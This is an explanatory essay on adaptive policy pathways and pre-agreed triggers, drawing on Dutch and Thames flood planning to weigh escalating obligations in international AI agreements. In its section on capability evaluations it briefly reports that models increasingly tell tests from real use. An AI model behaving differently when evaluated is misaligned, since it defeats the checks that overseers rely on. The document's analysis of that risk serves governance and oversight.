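# Adaptive policy pathways and pre-agreed triggers for international AI agreements

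## What problem would pre-agreed triggers solve in AI treaties?

A pre-agreed trigger is a value or event, chosen in advance, at which the parties to a plan or treaty must start a set action. Flood and climate planners use triggers in a family of methods called adaptive policy pathways, in which a plan changes course when a monitored indicator reaches a chosen value. In an international AI agreement, states could use triggers to accept light obligations at first and commit to heavier ones if AI systems reach specified abilities or if specified kinds of accident occur. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of such obligations, each stricter than the last and each with its own trigger.

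No binding international AI agreement with escalating triggers was in force in early December 2026. UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended that November with a plan to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but didn't explain how (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The case for triggers in AI treaties therefore rests on argument and on experience from other fields.

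### The timing dilemma

The argument starts from an old difficulty in regulating technology, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his description of a technology's early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the harm is plain, firms and users have built their affairs around the technology and resist changing it. In one of Collingridge's examples, engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that would have given them a reason to.

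Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to Collingridge's explanation of why late correction is so hard, which readers often overlook in favor of the dilemma itself. One cause is competition, which leads rival firms or states to focus on improving the line of technology they already have and lose interest in alternatives. Another is scale, because projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. Both descriptions fit the AI industry, whose developers had already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data center investment when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February of that year.

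The more than 100 experts who contributed to that report call the same bind an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The choice is harder because AI is improving quickly. By the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

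In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law scholar Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of risk regulation and concluded that the dilemma is real but often manageable. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where understanding was poor at first but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of precaution. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend mostly on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies that are hard to define. Parson put AI in the last group, a judgment that he based on historical cases and that predates today's models. The most advanced AI resembles nuclear power in one way, since a fairly small number of companies can afford to build it, but on Parson's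 account AI is still nearer the hard end.

Parson also recounts an argument about fisheries, by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, that may bear on triggers more directly than Collingridge's does. Nobody knows exactly how large a catch a fishery can sustain, and those who profit from fishing press governments to err toward a larger one. If the same holds for AI, a government that waits until a profitable model looks dangerous before deciding how to respond will face strong pressure to read the evidence optimistically. It would face less of that pressure if it settled its response beforehand, because no particular product would be at stake yet.

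### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Treaty-making adds delays of its own. Once negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, but signing is usually only a first step. It obliges a state to do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Twenty-nine countries took that step in July 2026, when they signed a treaty to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). A state normally consents to be bound by ratifying, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. Most treaties among many states then enter into force only when enough of them have ratified.

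The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding international instrument on AI, shows how slowly such agreements can take effect. It opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, more than two years after it opened, it was still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* then listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced on May 15.

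Even a treaty in force binds states, not the private companies that build most of the leading AI systems. Each state has to implement its duties through domestic law, and states may do this differently. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to companies through its own AI Act. Ukraine, on signing, promised only "other appropriate measures". Regional law can bind companies directly, and the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). But those rules cover the EU's market and don't govern what other governments do.

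Changing a treaty usually means repeating much of this process. An amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, so stricter terms go back to national legislatures, and a state that has come to dislike the regime can keep to the old terms. Some treaties provide quicker procedures. With a pre-agreed trigger, states ratify the stricter obligation at the outset, together with the condition that activates it, so they have already consented when the condition is met.

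### Fixed, reviewed and triggered limits

The simplest kind of commitment is a fixed limit. States might agree, for example, that no company may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train an AI model without a government license. This rule limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of text fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion adjustable values trained on 10 trillion fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the limit.

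Officials can estimate training compute before a model exists, which makes it attractive to regulate, but its relation to danger shifts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training and from using more computing power when a model generates an answer. Larger training runs still help, so a compute limit would catch some systems, but a company could stay below it and still build the kind of system that worried the negotiators. Parson saw the same problem in cloning and stem-cell work, where researchers easily sidestepped clumsy legal bans as their methods advanced.

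States can instead agree to reopen a limit on a schedule. They might keep the 10²⁶ ceiling and meet every two years to loosen or tighten it based on what they have learned. However, the schedule guarantees only a meeting. If the parties cannot agree, the old ceiling stays, so any party that benefits from it has a reason to block a change. AI can also change a great deal between meetings.

With a triggered limit, the parties negotiate the stricter rule in advance and leave only its activation for later. They might agree that if any model proves able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, each government must immediately require strong protection against theft of that model. AI companies have adopted such promises, called if-then commitments, for their own models. A Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that regulators could enforce them too.

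The primer's main political argument is that people can accept such a promise while disagreeing about when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon get real protection, while those who think it remote expect to pay for little more than testing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress toward global AI governance may become politically feasible only once a crisis has made inaction too damaging. If so, governments would be designing their rules during an emergency. With a trigger, they would already have negotiated the response, and the emergency would only set it in motion.

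These are good reasons, but they mostly concern Collingridge's second problem, the loss of control over time. Triggers help much less with the first, the lack of early knowledge. With a trigger, negotiators don't have to predict *when* a danger will appear, but they must still know which danger to name and roughly what to do about it. A newly discovered mechanism of harm, one of the types that Parson found hardest to manage, would not set off any trigger. An agreement with triggers would therefore probably need scheduled reviews as well.

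### The parts of a conditional commitment

A hypothetical treaty clause shows what negotiators would have to settle. Under the clause, a joint panel tests every frontier model (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). If the panel finds that a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, every party must, within ninety days, make developers on its territory secure such models against theft by terrorist groups. The duty ends when the panel finds that theft would no longer add to the danger.

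The *signpost* in this clause, meaning what the parties monitor, is how models perform in the panel's tests. These capability evaluations vary considerably in what they can establish. Ideally, as the Carnegie primer explains, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. That experiment would be unsafe. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these take time and money. When the primer appeared, most evaluations were simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a real project, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous in this respect, but a good score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

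Both inferences can fail. Testers may fail to elicit an ability that a model has, or a model may have memorized similar problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

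The *trigger* is the agreed value of the signpost, or the agreed event, at which the duty begins. A trigger that describes a level of AI ability in an if-then commitment is also called a capability threshold. Because the tests are weak, the primer recommends a buffer, so that the duty starts when results suggest the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has demonstrated it. The drawback is that some triggers will fire for models that turn out to be harmless.

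A *determining body*, which in the example is the panel, has to decide whether the trigger has fired. Its independence matters as much as its expertise. Genus and Stirling recall the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Agreeing on triggers early was supposed to avoid the pressure toward optimistic readings, but that pressure can return when the body makes its decision. Parson favors giving technically competent bodies more authority, but concedes that this moves power away from democratic decision-making. Governments may find that harder to accept from an international panel than from a domestic agency.

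The *obligation* is what the parties must do, which here is to protect the model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model and remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The primer's version is stricter. A developer that cannot provide the required safeguards should not release the model, or even store it, until it can.

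*Lead time* is the period between the trigger firing and the measure taking effect. The clause allows ninety days, which is realistic only if each state has already passed the necessary domestic law and developers have prepared the security. Some harms will happen sooner than that. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so an order to guard them a month later comes too late for that model.

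Finally, the *release condition* specifies when the duty ends or relaxes. Parson's reasoning suggests that it belongs in the first draft, though it is easy to neglect when the discussion is about tightening rules. States that adopt controls under deep uncertainty will get some of them wrong, so they need a way to loosen them as well as tighten them. In the example, the panel might lift the storage rule if new defenses made the weapon ineffective, or if later evidence showed that the original test had overstated what the model could do.

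## How do adaptive policy pathways work?

Signposts, triggers and lead times come from planning methods for deep uncertainty. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2015) uses that term for cases where experts don't know how a system works, how likely the possible futures are or how to value the outcomes, or where decision-makers disagree about these things. Planners have traditionally forecast the most likely future and chosen the best plan for it, but a small error in the forecast can ruin such a plan. Building for the worst case instead is likely to be very costly and may still leave them open to surprises. In an adaptive plan, they take the steps they need now and decide in advance what to watch and how to respond to it.

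### Where the method came from

The idea of a signpost dates from work that RAND, an American research institute, did for the US Army around 1990. The Army wanted to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead and had been extrapolating trends, but trends become poor predictors when the future is very uncertain. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposed starting from an organization's existing plan. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that plausible events could break within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts, which are signs that the assumption is weakening. They also define shaping actions, meant to protect the assumption (or to break it, if its failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails.

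Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but their own examples suggest that a signpost can have one quality without the other. The Army assumed, for instance, that it would keep a primary role in maintaining stability around the world. Nobody would have a reason to fake the United Nations intervening in a conflict instead, but even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not settle whether the Army's role had changed. Technological signposts, such as a rival demonstrating a new weapon, were easier to interpret. They also gave a rough timetable, because the Army knew about how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a weapon in the field. But a rival could misrepresent them. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to worry about such deception, which flood planners rarely face. In that respect, the method's original military use is closer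 to their problem than its later use in water management.

Walker, Rahman and Cave outlined the next version, adaptive policymaking, in 2001. Planners set a critical value, the trigger, for each signpost and prepare a response. Walker says preparation may mean carrying out studies and engineering design, or arranging political and financial support, and then keeping the results until the trigger is reached. The response may defend the plan without changing it, correct it, or take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If the original analysis is clearly no longer valid, the response may be to reassess the whole plan. Reassessment matters for a treaty because it gives the parties a way to respond when monitoring shows that they misunderstood the problem.

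Adaptive policymaking left open how much change a policy could withstand. Climate researchers had usually approached that question by working out the effects of a given scenario. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) instead started with the existing Dutch strategies for flood defense, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbor, and asked how long each would remain effective. An adaptation tipping point is the condition beyond which a measure no longer meets its objective. Climate scientists use "tipping point" differently, for a self-reinforcing shift in the climate. The study found that rising seas and a changing climate were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there, so the approach also helped show which problem would come first.

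A practical reason for working backwards was that a tipping point stays the same when climate scenarios are revised, although its expected date may move. When the Netherlands published new scenarios in 2006, officials had to update all the plans that relied on the old ones.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) then combined adaptive policymaking with adaptation pathways, a technique for sequencing measures by their tipping points. Adaptive policymaking provided monitoring and prepared responses, but little guidance on how to order them. Planners could use the pathways technique to see which measure might follow which, but not to turn the result into a plan. Most people now use "adaptive policy pathways" to mean the combined method, and planners in several countries have applied it or similar methods to flood risk.

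### Drawing up a plan

Haasnoot and colleagues divide the work into ten steps, the last two being to carry out the plan and to monitor it. They illustrate the steps with a heavily simplified case study of the IJsselmeer, a large lake in the Netherlands that stores fresh water for dry periods. They offered the case as a first test of the method.

Planners first define success in terms they can measure. For the lake, success meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, and no harm to nature. Politicians sometimes prefer vague targets, which make it hard to tell whether a measure has failed. A treaty would have the same problem if its stated objective were, say, to keep AI "safe".

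Next, the planners test the current policy against a range of futures. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 cm by 2100, and the population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million. If the policy falls short of its objective in some of these futures, the planners list measures that might close the gap and estimate how long each would keep working. On these estimates, the existing policy for the lake would last about 30 years, and modest improvements would add ten. Raising the water level by 10 cm would be enough until 2050–2060, by 60 cm until 2070–2090, and by 1.1 meters until after 2100. No suitable fast computer model of the area existed, so the estimates came from expert judgment and earlier studies, on the assumption that the climate and the economy would change at a steady pace. The method can work with rough estimates, such as that a measure will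 probably last about 50 years, with a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 60.

Planners then arrange the measures into sequences, or pathways, in which a new measure takes over before the previous one reaches its tipping point. They discard illogical sequences. They would not start with the 1.1-meter rise, for instance, because it might never be necessary and would still be available later.

A few pathways remain, and which ones people prefer depends on their values. Haasnoot and colleagues drew three. People who trust government to control nature would manage the lake's level, those who put the environment and equality first would fit farming to the available water, and those who trust markets would rely on better technology and hardier crops. The pathways partly overlapped, so everyone could agree to begin by using water more efficiently without yet resolving their disagreements about later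 steps. Agreeing on a first step might also help states that support testing AI models but disagree about what should follow, provided that testing doesn't favor one side's preferred pathway.

For each preferred pathway, the planners work out contingency actions. Some actions keep a future measure available. For example, planning rules can stop people from building where the lake may need to rise. Others correct side effects, for example by creating new shallows and islands to replace the bird habitat that higher water would drown. Signposts and triggers determine when these actions and the next main measures begin. The area of farmland and the choice of crops looked like good indicators for water demand, because they change slowly and officials can monitor them well.

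The final document lists what officials should do immediately, what they should do to keep options open, and what they should monitor. In the IJsselmeer example, they would start with more flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. They wouldn't need the largest rise in the lake's level before about 2080, but would protect the space for it from the start. They would also have later measures ready for when action became easier, for example if a very dry year increased public support.

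### Reading the map

The pathways map looks like a metro map on which time runs from left to right. Each measure is a horizontal line that ends in a terminal, which marks the measure's tipping point. Circles mark transfer stations, where planners can switch to another measure. Planners can move only from left to right. Every complete route across the map meets the minimum standard, and a scorecard beside the map compares the routes' costs and side effects.

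In the example that Haasnoot and colleagues give, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. At that point the planners have four choices:

- Measures A and D would each work for the rest of the century in every scenario.
- Measure B would last about five years, after which they would have to change to one of the others.
- Measure C would last the century in every scenario except one, which the map labels X. If X occurred, they would have to switch.

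The map has nine routes, counting the possible transfers. It shows that anyone who chose B would soon have to pay for a second measure as well. Someone looking only at the next few years might miss this and choose B if it were cheap. Choosing C is a bet that scenario X won't happen, which may be reasonable if A and D cost far more.

The map may have several time axes, one for each scenario, because a tipping point is a condition, and the date it is reached depends on the scenario. For example, a dike that can cope with another 50 cm of sea-level rise will reach its tipping point in 62.5 years if the sea rises by 8 mm a year, but in a little over 31 years if it rises by 16 mm a year. Some maps therefore show centimeters of rise on the horizontal axis, with the corresponding years for each scenario underneath.

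The tipping point moves if the objective changes. Newer modeling of the IJsselmeer suggested that the published pathways would limit water shortages to about once in 100 years. For the original target of once in ten years, the existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. A government reluctant to act could thus postpone a tipping point by accepting more frequent shortages. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* from PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, describe adjusting objectives as an often overlooked adaptation strategy. It may be sensible where the original target was too strict. Among treaty parties, though, it would also be an easy way to avoid an obligation without openly refusing it, so the objective probably needs as much protection as the trigger.

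### Setting the trigger

A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because most measures take years to prepare. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) count back from the tipping point by the lead time to find the "decision node", the last moment when a government can choose the next measure and still have it working in time. If the government waits longer, it will miss its objective until the new measure is in place.

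Suppose that it takes 15 years to decide on and build the dike's successor. When the sea rises at a steady rate, the calculation is

trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time).

At 8 mm a year, the sea rises 12 cm in 15 years, so work must start at 50 − 12 = 38 cm. At 16 mm a year, it rises 24 cm, so the trigger must be 50 − 24 = 26 cm.

| Rate of rise | Rise in 15 years | Trigger | Years until trigger | Years until tipping point |
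|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | 12 cm | 38 cm | 47.5 | 62.5 |
| 16 mm a year | 24 cm | 26 cm | 16.25 | 31.25 |

When the rate doubles, the time until the tipping point halves, but the time until the trigger falls by about two-thirds, because preparation still takes 15 years. Planners who consider only the tipping point will therefore overestimate how much time they have left to decide.

Setting the trigger too high has different consequences from setting it too low. If the government sets it at 38 cm and the sea rises at 16 mm a year, the water will pass 50 cm seven and a half years before the new dike is ready. If the government sets it at 26 cm and the sea rises at only 8 mm a year, the dike will be finished 15 years before anyone needs it. The government will have spent the money early, and perhaps built to a design that later knowledge would have improved. Most people would accept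 that to avoid several years of inadequate protection, but the choice would be harder if the new dike were very expensive or might prove unnecessary.

The rate of rise is therefore worth monitoring as well as the level, so that officials can revise the trigger. They can also split the response into stages. If design and permits take five of the 15 years, the government might begin those on weak evidence of faster rise. Only ten years of work would then remain, so at 16 mm a year it could delay the decision to build until the level reaches 34 cm. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend a similar division in their 2018 paper, in which weak signals prompt research and preparation and stronger ones prompt large investments.

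A signpost can be slow to give a reliable signal. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track a cause, such as sea level, from those that track a policy's performance, such as flood damage. Damage is more persuasive to the officials responsible, but many other things affect damage and severe floods are rare, so a trend may take a long time to show. In half of their simulated records of Dutch drought under strong warming, the trend became detectable on the usual statistical test between about 2025 and 2035. Planners can get an earlier signal by accepting weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. The subtraction above doesn't account for this difficulty, since it treats the current level and rate as known. It also assumes a constant rate, and an indicator that grows exponentially needs a trigger much further back.

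### How one measure closes off another

Choosing one measure can also change which measures are possible later. Planners call this path dependence. Suppose the region behind the dike has two options for its next measure. It can raise the existing dike, which would protect the region against up to 100 cm of sea level rise, or build a new dike further inland, which would protect against up to 150 cm but give up some farmland to the sea. Either would currently take 15 years.

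The region raises the dike. The farmland behind it now seems safe, so developers build houses there. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013), in a review also titled *Adapt or Perish*, mention that dikes can prompt urban development that influences later policy options. If the region later wants the inland dike, it will have to buy out whole neighborhoods first, and the project might take 30 years instead of 15. At 16 mm a year, the sea rises 48 cm in that time, so the trigger for the inland dike would be 100 − 48 = 52 cm. But the raised dike was finished when the sea reached 50 cm, so the government would have to decide to abandon its new defense little more than a year after completing it. Few governments would do that. If residents could block the purchases, the inland dike would no longer be an option on the map.

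If the region had kept the farmland free of houses, the lead time would still be 15 years and the trigger would be 76 cm. At the same rate of rise, the region would have more than 16 years between finishing the raised dike and having to decide. A planning rule made at the start could therefore preserve an option that would be almost impossible to recover later. By contrast, a region that builds inland first can probably still raise that dike afterwards.

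The IJsselmeer example contains a choice of this kind. As the sea rises, the lake will no longer drain into it by gravity at its present level. Officials could raise both the lake and its dikes, or they could install much larger pumps and keep the lake at its present level. The pumps would solve the flood problem, but keeping the level fixed would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water for droughts. Officials responsible only for flood safety might never notice this effect.

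Earlier measures can also make later ones easier. In one of Haasnoot and colleagues' 2018 examples, a measure needs very little lead time when it builds on an earlier one. This suggests that states could shorten the lead time of a later AI obligation by first taking steps that contribute to it, such as training inspectors whom a stricter regime would also need.

### How pathways differ from related methods

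Robust decision making, another method from RAND, is mainly a way of testing plans. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running computer models hundreds to thousands of times to see how a plan performs across many plausible futures. Analysts then look for the combinations of conditions in which the plan fails and modify it. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but it requires a model that links actions to consequences and doesn't by itself produce a sequence of measures. Real options analysis puts a monetary value on flexibility. Planners can use it to assess whether it is worth paying extra now for foundations that could carry a higher dike later. Standard versions need probabilities, which are often missing under deep uncertainty, and many applications neglect path dependence. Pathways show the order of decisions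 and the options that each one closes, and planners can draw a first version from expert judgment alone. But pathways need a measurable objective, and the map becomes unwieldy with several objectives or many possible measures.

These methods can be used together. Deep South Challenge's *Decision making in our Uncertain World* (2023), a New Zealand guide, classifies pathways as a way to create plans and robust decision making as a way to analyze them. It recommends using at least one method of each type. Dutch researchers have used real options analysis to compare the costs and benefits of different pathways for freshwater supply.

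Showing that any of these planning methods leads to better decisions is difficult. Dewar and colleagues conceded that the outcome of a single plan proves nothing about the method behind it unless a competing plan runs alongside, which rarely happens. They proposed judging a method by whether planners find it useful. Pathways have done well by that standard. Dutch officials took an interest in the maps and triggers, and the national Delta Programme included the IJsselmeer example in its guidance. This is evidence that officials can understand and draw up such plans, but it doesn't show whether they will act when a trigger is reached, perhaps decades later and at great expense.

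## Have signposts worked in practice, and does the method carry over to AI?

Flood planners in England, the Netherlands and New Zealand have used signposts long enough to show how officials respond to them. Officials have brought deadlines forward and called for stronger measures. Cases in which a trigger was met and funding for the next measure followed are much harder to find.

### London moves its deadlines

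The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 meters, according to the agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

The estuary's 330 km of walls and embankments work with the Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river in east London. Upstream of the barrier, the walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the gates against storm tides. As the sea rises, ordinary tides will threaten to top the walls, and the agency will have to close the gates more often. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable, so the agency limits them to an average of 50 a year. The upstream walls reach their tipping point when the agency must raise them to stay within that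 limit.

Closures are one of ten indicators in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the ten-year monitoring review. The others are sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defenses, people and property, erosion, habitat, the river's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. It keeps the required wall heights fixed and changes only the deadlines for owners to meet them.

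The ten-year review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The Environment Agency decided to plan for the highest official British projection, a rise of 1.15 meters between 1990 and 2100. In 2023 it published new dates, which its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* compares with the old ones.

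| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also corrected the time it allows for planning the downstream upgrades, from five years to between ten and fifteen. The 2040 deadline has not changed, so planning must start between 2025 and 2030, and that calculation excludes construction time.

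These revisions gave the owners of the upstream walls 27 years' notice, as an adaptive plan should, but no trigger had fired. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, credit the move from 2065 to 2050 to a computer model they helped to build. The model simulates future closures under different tides, storm surges and river flows, and showed that natural tidal cycles would increase closures in some years, in addition to the effect of the rising sea. The agency acted on this forecast, and on its own decision to plan more cautiously, while the number of closures still showed no clear trend.

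A national agency can do that on its own authority. The parties to a treaty would first have to agree on the model and on how pessimistic a scenario to use, and a reluctant government could dispute either.

### How long a trend takes to show

The barrier opened in 1982, and by 2020 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in yearly closures because the numbers vary too much. Only eight of those years had more than five closures, yet the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014 had 50. That total equaled the limit but did not breach it, because the limit applies to the average. Averaging keeps the agency from overreacting to a single bad winter, but several years may pass before anyone can be sure that the average has exceeded the limit.

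River flows are also hard to interpret. Over 30 years, 93% of the flows the agency analyzed had increased, but it still couldn't tell a lasting change from natural variation. Records of about 50 years gave stronger evidence of change in roughly a third of cases. However, weirs and changes in land use had affected many of those rivers, so climate may not have been the cause.

A rough calculation shows why some signposts take so much longer than others. Suppose that an indicator rises by *b* a year and also varies randomly from year to year, with a standard deviation of *s*. After *n* yearly readings, the standard error of the estimated trend is about 3.5*s*/*n*^1.5. The trend passes the usual statistical test when it is about twice its standard error, which happens after roughly

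*n* = (7*s*/*b*)^(2/3) years.

If sea level rises by 3.6 mm a year, the time planners need to detect the trend depends on how much the readings vary. If they vary by 3 cm, as yearly averages might, planners have only about an even chance of detecting the trend after about 15 years. If they vary by 24 cm, as the highest water level of each year might, reaching the same chance takes about 60 years. Detection takes longer if high years tend to follow high years.

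This is a problem because people suffer from the extremes, not from the average. Planners can get an earlier answer by monitoring the average and using a model to infer what will happen to the extremes, as the Environment Agency did, but that answer depends on the model.

In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* (2018), New Zealand researchers Stephens, Bell and Lawrence tried basing triggers on the number of floods that reached a set height within a fixed monitoring period. They estimated the chance that a given count would prompt action too early or too late. They concluded that planners could set triggers that would almost certainly fire before the harmful threshold was reached, but that it was difficult to avoid acting too early.

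To see why, suppose that a town can cope with an average of one such flood per decade but needs to act when the average reaches three, and that floods occur independently.

| Trigger | Chance of firing in a decade when the average is still one | Chance of not firing in a decade when the average is three |
|---|---|---|
| Three floods in ten years | 8% | 42% |
| Two floods in ten years | 26% | 20% |

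The lower trigger halves the risk of missing the change but more than triples the risk of a false alarm. A town can't easily undo a relocation prompted by a false alarm, so the council might use the lower trigger only to start preparing.

Planners still don't know how much early warning systems help in practice. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise*, a joint paper by Dutch scientists and policymakers, recommends investigating how far these systems can support timely decisions. The question was still open in the Netherlands, where researchers developed much of the method, which suggests that the evidence remains limited.

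### The Dutch reviews

In the Netherlands, a standing committee monitors signposts. The Delta Programme's *Signal Group* describes a panel of experts from bodies such as the national statistics office, the meteorological institute and several research institutes. Each year it advises the Delta Commissioner, the official who leads the country's water program, on whether new developments justify changing the strategy. After an external evaluation, the group added members who could follow social and economic changes as well as physical ones.

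This is a useful but incomplete model for a treaty's determining body. The infrastructure ministry attends only as an observer, which gives the group some independence from the people who would have to pay. However, one member comes from Rijkswaterstaat, the ministry's operating agency. The group also can only advise, so it doesn't decide that a trigger has been met, and nobody has to act on its findings.

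The larger changes come from a reassessment every six years. Officials reported the results of the first in the program's 2021 edition. The second began in mid-2023, and the commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented it on September 7, 2026. According to *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, an account by the regional water authority HHNK, the reviewers identified which existing choices would last, which needed adjusting, and where the country should prepare alternatives.

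Verdaas told the government that it could not carry on as before. He called for spending on flood defense, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). The review recommended new pumps at IJmuiden, which might cost €2 billion, and immediate preparations to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. It also recommended letting the IJsselmeer hold more water for dry summers, a still-available option that Haasnoot and colleagues had included on their 2013 map of the lake.

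The review took place because it was due, not because a signpost had reached a set value. Events that summer may still have helped its reception. The Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years, the government had formally declared a water shortage, and Verdaas cited the summer's extremes when he made his case. A country that began its analysis only after the drought would not have had such a list of measures ready.

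### Why plans stall

Neither London's new dates nor Verdaas's recommendations committed any money. The closest thing to a fired trigger in the Thames review is a modest one, the Environment Agency's target that at least 98% of the fixed defenses meet their required condition. The figure had slipped from 98.6% to 97.5%, and the agency said it would prioritize repairing the defenses that fell short, a routine response under its existing maintenance program. Triggers are probably most reliable in cases like this, where the official who reads the indicator doesn't need to ask anyone for a new budget.

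Building higher walls or a new barrier is different. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* put the cost of the whole Thames plan at £16 billion. Eleven years after first publishing the plan, the Environment Agency was still planning to develop an investment strategy by 2025 and produce a plan for raising the defenses by 2030, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*. Dutch officials have a dedicated fund, but the 2025 edition of the Delta Programme reported that the commissioner did not think it was large enough, mainly because more dikes needed upgrading than expected. He also wanted employers and schools to train enough people to do the work.

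Divided responsibility adds to the delay. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the Thames's fixed defenses, or 39% by length. Landowners and other organizations look after the rest. Along part of the river, mostly in London, an 1879 law lets the agency do the work itself and charge owners who neglect it. Elsewhere, the agency has no express power to make owners maintain their defenses.

New Zealand has had similar trouble. In Hawke's Bay, community panels recommended pathways in 2018 for responding to sea-level rise along separate stretches of coast, but the area's three councils then spent years settling which of them should lead the work and how to pay for it.

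These cases suggest that a treaty clause would stall for much the same reasons if it specified a signpost and a trigger but not who must act or who pays. But they can't show that triggers fail, because most of the large decisions in these plans are decades away and planners have had few chances to test the triggers.

### What changes with AI

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) urge policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. They argue that small changes in AI systems, as in ecosystems and financial markets, can have large and unexpected effects, so regulators need to respond to new information instead of relying on a fixed rule. That is a good reason to want an adaptive agreement, but flood planners work under conditions that AI negotiators would not have.

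The most obvious difference is speed. At its recent rate, the sea at Southend rises about 2 cm in the six years between reviews. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. Even at the lower rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years. At these rates, states that needed two years to prepare for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have to start when the largest models used only 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth as much.

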